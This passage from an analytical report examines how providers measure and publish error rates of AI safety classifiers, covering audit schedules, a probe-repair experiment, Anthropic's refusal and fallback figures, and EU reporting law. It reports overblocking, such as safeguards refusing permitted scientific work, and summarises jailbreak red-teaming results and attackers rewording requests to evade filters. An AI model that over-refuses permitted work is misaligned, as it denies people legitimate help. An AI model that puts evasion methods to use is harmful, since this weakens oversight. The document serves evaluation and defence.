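The most direct problem arises when engineers use the layer's own verdicts as training labels. In the running example, 700 of the 1,500 requests labelled "harmful" would be harmless, and all 200 misses would be labelled "harmless". The new classifier would learn the old one's mistakes. Having people relabel the blocked requests would correct the labels on the wrong blocks but not on the misses. Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector did well on its own labels, but the attacks it faced changed slowly and weren't designed to fool it.

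Blocking also changes who uses the service and what they send. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) calls one form of this a sampling feedback loop and gives the example of non-native speakers who stop using products that work badly for them. If half the biologists in the running example left, wrong blocks would fall from 700 to 640 a day and the overall FPR from 0.070% to 0.064%, but the remaining biologists would still face an FPR of 6%.

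People who break the rules react too. If 40% of the violators in the high band reworded their requests and got through, the lower threshold would catch 72 more violations instead of 120. The number of wrong blocks for each extra violation caught would rise from 28 to 47. The provider can't predict this reaction from old logs, so it has to measure again after the change.

A test sample also becomes less reliable the more engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true precision of 53%, and each is scored on 300 labels. If the errors in their scores are independent, the highest score will be about 58%. Versions tested on the same requests have related errors, which makes this overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

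Three safeguards help with these problems:

- **A reserved sample.** The provider keeps part of its labelled sample away from anyone who trains classifiers or sets thresholds. Once the results for the period are final, engineers can have the old sample, because the next measurement will use new requests. All requests from one conversation should go into the same part.
- **Random review that ignores scores.** If the auditor samples by score band, about 500 of the 5,000 daily labels can go to allowed requests chosen purely at random. This raises the standard error on the example's misses only from 94 to about 99. The random part should contain about three misses a month, so finding 15 would suggest a fault in the scores or the weights.
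- **Frozen evaluation periods.** For a week or a month, the provider leaves the classifier, thresholds, policy and labeller unchanged. If an emergency forces a change, the analyst splits the period at that point and reports the two parts separately.

### A repair loop tested on 100 drift episodes

Sandoval and Topcu's Regime-Conditional Verification goes beyond raising alarms. Its probes can also reverse the classifier's verdict when they estimate that it is more likely wrong than right. The provider can therefore repair the system by retraining the probes, which are small, and leave the classifier alone. Sandoval and Topcu tested this in 100 simulated drift episodes, using the same classifier and kinds of harm as in their detection test. After an alarm, the loop works like this:

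1. It takes 300 new labels from traffic with the same mixture as at the time of the alarm, and uses them to retrain and calibrate the probes.
2. It tests the retrained probes on a separate set of 300 labels.
3. It accepts them if recall is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the drift, and the false positive rate is at most 5 points above.
4. If they fail, it adds 300 more training labels and tries again, up to four attempts in all.
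5. If the fourth attempt fails, the provider has to retrain the classifier itself.

The loop met the earlier standard, within these tolerances, in 79 of the 100 episodes, including 64 on the first attempt. It used a median of 600 labels and a maximum of 1,500. With as many labels as the data allowed, it met the standard in 87 episodes.

That result is promising for so few labels, but "repaired" overstates it. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 cases, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight. The median gain was 1.4 points. In many episodes the old probes may already have been close to the standard, so passing the test doesn't show that retraining helped.

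The test is also imprecise. The measured recall has a standard error of 3 to 7 points, about as large as the tolerance, and up to four candidates are tested on the same 300 labels. In one episode that the loop had failed to repair, a retrained probe failed on a set of 300 labels but passed on a larger set of 2,820. The standard also resets after each repair, so the rule would allow recall to fall by up to 5 points each time. In the running example, a 5-point tolerance on the FPR would allow about 50,000 extra wrong blocks a day.

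The biggest weakness is probably that a language model, GPT-5-Nano, supplied both the training labels and the test labels. If it consistently misreads part of the policy, the probes learn the mistake and the test counts it as correct. Sandoval and Topcu checked the original probes, before any drift, against human labels. For the classifier and dataset used in the repair test, the probes raised agreement with the language model from 92.3% to 94.3%, while agreement with the human labels fell slightly, from 95.0% to 94.6%. Agreement with the human labels rose in four of the six combinations of classifier and dataset they tried. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, since the language model applied a policy with an extra rule, but a provider can't assume that.

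*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that automatically revising a system based on an unreliable judge can make it worse than leaving it unchanged. It recommends checking repairs with something outside the revision loop. For a safety layer, the obvious choice is a set of human labels that neither the judge nor the probes have influenced.

### A working audit schedule

This work has no standard schedule. A report from the US standards agency, NIST (2026), describes repeated calls for more guidance on monitoring AI systems after release. The following schedule would suit the example service.

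| When | Tasks | Human labels |
|---|---|---:|
| Daily | Check block, escalation and failure rates; run planted violations; label the day's samples | about 690 |
| Weekly | Update the precision trend; look for lasting rises in misses; have a second person label a random tenth of the week's cases | about 480 |
| Monthly | Report FPR and FNR with margins of error; relabel a fixed set of old requests; review thresholds; add recent requests to the replay set | Only requests whose label changed |
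| Each release | Replay old requests; run a week in shadow; label disagreements; release in stages | about 600 |

People label 300 blocked requests and about 390 allowed ones each day. About 240 of the allowed requests are ones a language model flagged as violations, which people check as described earlier. The other 150 are high-band requests that the model marked as permitted. Labelling these should uncover about 16 missed violations a month and so show whether the model's sensitivity is falling. At a minute per request, the labelling takes under 12 hours a day. Without a reliable labelling model, the service would need the 5,000 score-band labels, and about 94% of its labelling would go to allowed traffic.

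Running the new version in shadow mode for a week produces about 4,200 disagreements with the current version. Labelling a random 300 of the cases that only the new version blocks, and a random 300 that only the current version blocks, would estimate the new version's 70 extra violations caught per day to within about 20.

Before the shadow run starts, the provider should write down the largest acceptable rise in misses and in wrong blocks. The people who run the measurement can see all the labels, but the engineers who built the classifier should see only the overall result until the release decision is final. Even a pass or fail gives the engineers some information, so the provider should limit the number of attempts on one reserved sample. An outside auditor should get the full results, including results for versions that failed, at the same time as whoever approves the release.

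The provider should also decide in advance which conditions will trigger a rollback, because a team that has just released a change will be inclined to wait for more data. The limits below are illustrative.

| Signal during the staged release | Roll back if |
|---|---|
| Failed checks | The rate stays above twice its normal level for ten minutes |
| Block rate, with half of accounts on each version | The new version blocks over 30% more than the old one in a day (the shadow run predicted 13%) |
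| Planted violations | The new version catches at least 5 points fewer than the old one |
| Labelled blocks | The FPR doubles for biologists or another group chosen in advance |

Planted violations are most useful for detecting new misses quickly, since labelled samples may take weeks to show a rise in misses. Rolling back can be dangerous if the new version closed a serious gap. In that case, the provider can use the old version for general traffic and run the new one only on the kind of request it was built to stop.

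## What providers publish and what it shows

People outside a provider can't sample its traffic or label its requests. They have to rely on what the provider publishes, often a single percentage in an announcement. To interpret one, a reader needs six details:

- **Numerator:** whether the provider counted refusals, fallbacks, flags or confirmed mistakes.
- **Denominator:** all traffic, harmless traffic or a test set.
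- **Unit:** requests, conversations, sessions or users.
- **Period:** the dates, and which version was running.
- **Labels:** whether anybody checked the counted cases against the policy.
- **Matching miss rate:** how many violations the same system let through at the same threshold.

The miss rate is the figure providers most often leave out. Any provider can lower its block rate by raising the threshold for blocking, so a low block rate is a good sign only if the miss rate has also stayed low.

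### How an increase became a rate

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals with and without Anthropic's first published classifiers on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference of 19 conversations. Anthropic's announcement of the paper describes this difference as not statistically significant.

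The 0.38% figure applies only to a version that blocked chemical-weapons content. A version with broader rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. An earlier prototype refused about 44%. The paper's best-known safety result comes from that prototype. In over 3,000 hours of attacks, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on nearly all harmful questions in a field. The 0.38% version missed 4.4% of synthetic jailbreak attempts, compared with 86% without classifiers. When Anthropic put a version that blocked chemical-weapons content online for a week, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

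A year later, Cunningham and colleagues cited 0.38% as the earlier system's refusal rate, but the original figure is an increase in that rate and excludes what the model already refused on its own. They compared it with 0.05% for their new production system, which is a share of queries, not conversations. In its article on the new system, Anthropic calls the difference an 87% drop.

The 2026 paper's own table supports a much smaller improvement.

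| System | Production queries refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack attempts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier, which reads replies together with prompts | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The drop from 0.073% to 0.050% is about 32%. The production system refuses more often than the two systems before it, but costs far less to run than either. These comparisons are rough because the systems guarded different Claude models. The refusal rates also depend partly on the team's decision to set thresholds that would refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of chats.

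### What 0.05% can and cannot establish

The production figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, so it counts queries the system would have refused. Anthropic's article describes it as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of queries refused and reports no labels.

Like any unlabelled block rate, 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic wrongly refused, but it doesn't measure precision or missed violations. It covers only this system, and users can also be refused by the model itself or blocked by any other classifiers in the product.

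The attack results are the closest thing to a matching miss rate, but they count only high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. An attack that gets five answers doesn't count. The production system had 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, the lowest rate in the table, but its ranking is uncertain because that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

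### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Anthropic published more about Fable 5's safeguards than about those of most earlier models, but almost every figure lacks at least one of the six details.

| Date | Published figure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions | Share of requests affected; share of fallbacks that were wrong; rates for biologists and security engineers |
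| 30 June | A retrained classifier blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases | Number of cases; catch rate for other techniques; number of extra harmless requests flagged |
| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in tests | Starting rate; make-up of the tests; change in misses |
| 1 September | 85% fewer interventions on biology questions; roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity per session for some users | Baseline for the 85%; which users see the 60% |

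#### Launch

The 5% in Anthropic's launch announcement is a share of sessions, while the 0.05% above is a share of requests, so the two aren't directly comparable. If a session has 20 requests and each affected session contains one fallback, 5% of sessions is 0.25% of requests. If half the requests in each affected session go to the weaker model, it is 2.5%. The rules behind the 5% were also much broader. Fable 5 handed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 by design, as well as many cybersecurity requests and suspected attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities.

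An average over all sessions doesn't show how this affected scientists. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If the first score covers only answered questions, the safeguards blocked about 40% of all the questions in the set.

Outsiders can sometimes work out a fallback rate that nobody has published. On a test of agents called Agents' Last Exam, the same article gives a pass rate of 22.8% for tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% for tasks diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. The overall rate is a weighted average of the other two, so the diverted share was

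(22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) = 15%

Rounding in the published rates means the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 18%.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the technical report published at launch, describes very low rates of over-refusal. These rates measure the model's own answers to test prompts, not the decisions of the classifiers around it, so they don't contradict the other figures.

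The 5% probably also left out a safeguard on frontier model development that was once hidden. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card passage in which Anthropic described it. The safeguard limited the model's effectiveness instead of switching models, so a count of fallbacks would miss it. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it promised in a statement quoted by Willison that the API would return a reason for each refusal, which lets customers count the blocks themselves.

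#### The retrained classifiers

The 99% figure from Anthropic's redeployment post is the catch rate for one known technique that Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise. It can't serve as an estimate of the false negative rate (FNR), because attackers can use other techniques. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, so the launch figure of under 5% may have been too low for July.

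The August figure has the opposite gap, because an 85% cut in fallbacks doesn't show how many violations the new biology classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks in a test, 50 of them on requests that violated the policy. After the cut, 150 remain. If they include all 50 violations, precision has risen from 5% to 33% and the new classifier misses no more than the old one. If they include only 20, it misses 30 more. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which makes a collapse in detection unlikely but doesn't give a miss rate.

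The September figures accompanied Fable 5.1 and come from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The 85% reduction may be the August improvement reported again. If it were a further reduction, only about 2% of the original biology fallbacks would remain, instead of 15%. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 compares the new safeguards with those of Fable 5 at launch, which suggests that the August and September figures describe the same improvement.

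The same system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Blocks inside the safety margin are intentional, so they wouldn't count under this definition. In August, Anthropic had counted very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives, so readers can't safely compare claims about "fewer false positives" across the two documents.

A benchmark table that Anthropic published in September is more informative than the percentages. It includes both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the developer paddo (2026), reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and that a footnote attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards. Apart from chance variation between runs, the safeguards must have affected at least 5.1% of the tasks,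 and probably more, since the fallback model can finish some of the tasks it takes over. The comparison has a clear denominator and measures the safeguards' effect in failed tasks, although a benchmark isn't live traffic.

paddo also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. A provider that counts each fallback as a violation stopped would leave those out, so a published miss rate should include harmful replies from the weaker model.

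Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic says on the model's product page that the safeguards still send "many queries" about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models, but it doesn't give a rate.

### What complaint counts can prove

When a provider publishes no error rate, people often count complaints instead. Fortune describes a wave of complaints in early 2026, after Anthropic changed its coding tool Claude Code with little notice and developers said it had got worse. A sudden rise like that is good evidence that something changed, especially if many people describe the same fault starting on the same day. Confirmed reports also give a minimum number of affected users.

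A count of complaints doesn't give a rate. If complaints rise from 100 to 300 a month while the number of users doubles, complaints per user have risen by half. Publicity can also add complaints. In June, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, and people who expect a fault are more likely to notice and report it. Complaints can fall even if the safeguards haven't improved, because users who leave stop complaining. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards.

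Complaints are also poor evidence of what caused a problem. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users insisted that the model had become less intelligent. By paddo's account, an outside benchmarking company found within a day that the model was unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The users had noticed a real problem but blamed the wrong component. A published fallback rate for coding tasks probably would have corrected their mistake.

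### Meta and OpenAI by the same test

Meta's precision figure for Facebook, about 91% in the first half of 2026, meets more of the test's requirements than any of Anthropic's block rates because it is based on labelled removals. Meta also estimates prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts. Prevalence reflects missed violations, but it is based on views while precision is based on posts, so a reader can't combine the two into a false negative rate.

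OpenAI's best-known figures measure how often a sensitive subject comes up. The company estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first figure is seven times the second because it counts users rather than messages. Neither figure shows how often a safeguard acted or whether it was right to act.

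### Legal duties to report error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other intermediaries, comes closest of any law to requiring such figures. Article 15 requires all but the smallest providers to publish a content moderation report at least once a year. For automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and break down these indicators by official EU language.

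The Act doesn't say which indicators to use, and accuracy, the obvious choice, is nearly useless. In the running example, the safety layer makes 999,100 correct decisions out of a million, an accuracy of 99.91%. A layer that allowed everything would be right 999,000 times, or 99.90%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia first circulated a better proposal in 2023, in which they interpret "accuracy" as precision and recall (1 minus the FNR). The example layer has a precision of 53% and a recall of 80%. The layer that allows everything has a recall of zero because it catches no violations. The drawback is that measuring recall requires labelling a large sample of allowed content.

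This duty probably doesn't apply to most of an AI model's safety layer. The Act defines content moderation as action against illegal or rule-breaking information that users of a service provide. A social network post clearly fits this definition and a prompt might, but a chatbot's reply may not, because it comes from the provider's own model. The chatbot would also have to count as an intermediary service, such as a search engine or a host. A web search feature, or a gallery where users share generated images, is more likely to be covered than an ordinary chat.

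The EU AI Act doesn't require providers to publish how often their guardrails wrongly block requests or miss violations. Providers of high-risk systems must state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but these concern the system's main task, such as ranking job applicants, and the instructions go to customers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the authorities.

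### A minimum set of figures

A provider could publish a six-row table that gives outsiders enough information to judge its safety layer. The table here covers 30 days of the running example and uses the score-band sample of 5,000 allowed requests a day.

| Figure | Example service |
|---|---|
| Requests and blocks, with refusals, cut-off replies and fallbacks listed separately | 30,000,000 requests; 45,000 blocks |
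| Precision, with margin and number of labels | 53% ± 1 point, from 9,000 labels |
| FNR, with margin and number of misses found | 20% ± 3 points, from about 545 misses in 150,000 labels |
| False positive rate (FPR), overall and for the groups most affected | 0.070% overall; 6.0% for biologists; 4.0% for security engineers |
| Definition of a wrong block | Any block of a request that the written policy permits, including blocks inside the safety margin |
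| Changes during the period | Dates of new classifiers, thresholds, policies and labellers |

A reader can calculate the counts for all four outcomes from the first three rows. A precision of 53% means that about 24,000 of the 45,000 blocks were correct and 21,000 were wrong. If the layer missed 20% of violations, the 24,000 correct blocks caught the other 80%, so there were about 30,000 violations and 6,000 misses. The other rows show whom the mistakes affected and whether the next report will be comparable with this one.

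Providers can publish error rates for both false blocks and missed violations, as Anthropic has done for the Claude Code classifier. Anthropic also gave the sample size, so readers can see how imprecise the miss rate is.

### Reasons to withhold some of them

Attackers also read these reports, and could use a table of miss rates by harm category and language to decide where to start. An update published soon after each release would let them check whether a gap was still open. Anthropic gave a related reason for at first hiding its safeguard on frontier model development. It said a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it.

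The argument is much weaker for an overall FNR. An attacker who knows that a layer misses 20% of violations still doesn't know which ones, and anyone with an account can learn more by testing the layer. A reasonable compromise is to publish the overall rate every quarter, delaying it if a serious gap is still open, and to give an auditor the breakdown by category in confidence. Exact thresholds and the wording of missed requests should stay private. False positive rates for groups of users are less risky to publish, as long as the groups are too large to identify anyone.

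Published rates can also make careful or strict providers look worse. A provider that searches harder for misses will report more of them than one with a careless labeller, and a provider with a strict policy will count violations that another permits. Companies may respond by narrowing their definitions, or by not measuring misses at all for fear that the result will be used in a lawsuit. An independent auditor who relabels a random part of each provider's sample under that provider's policy would expose careless labelling. Ranking providers by FNR would still mislead, because their policies would still differ.
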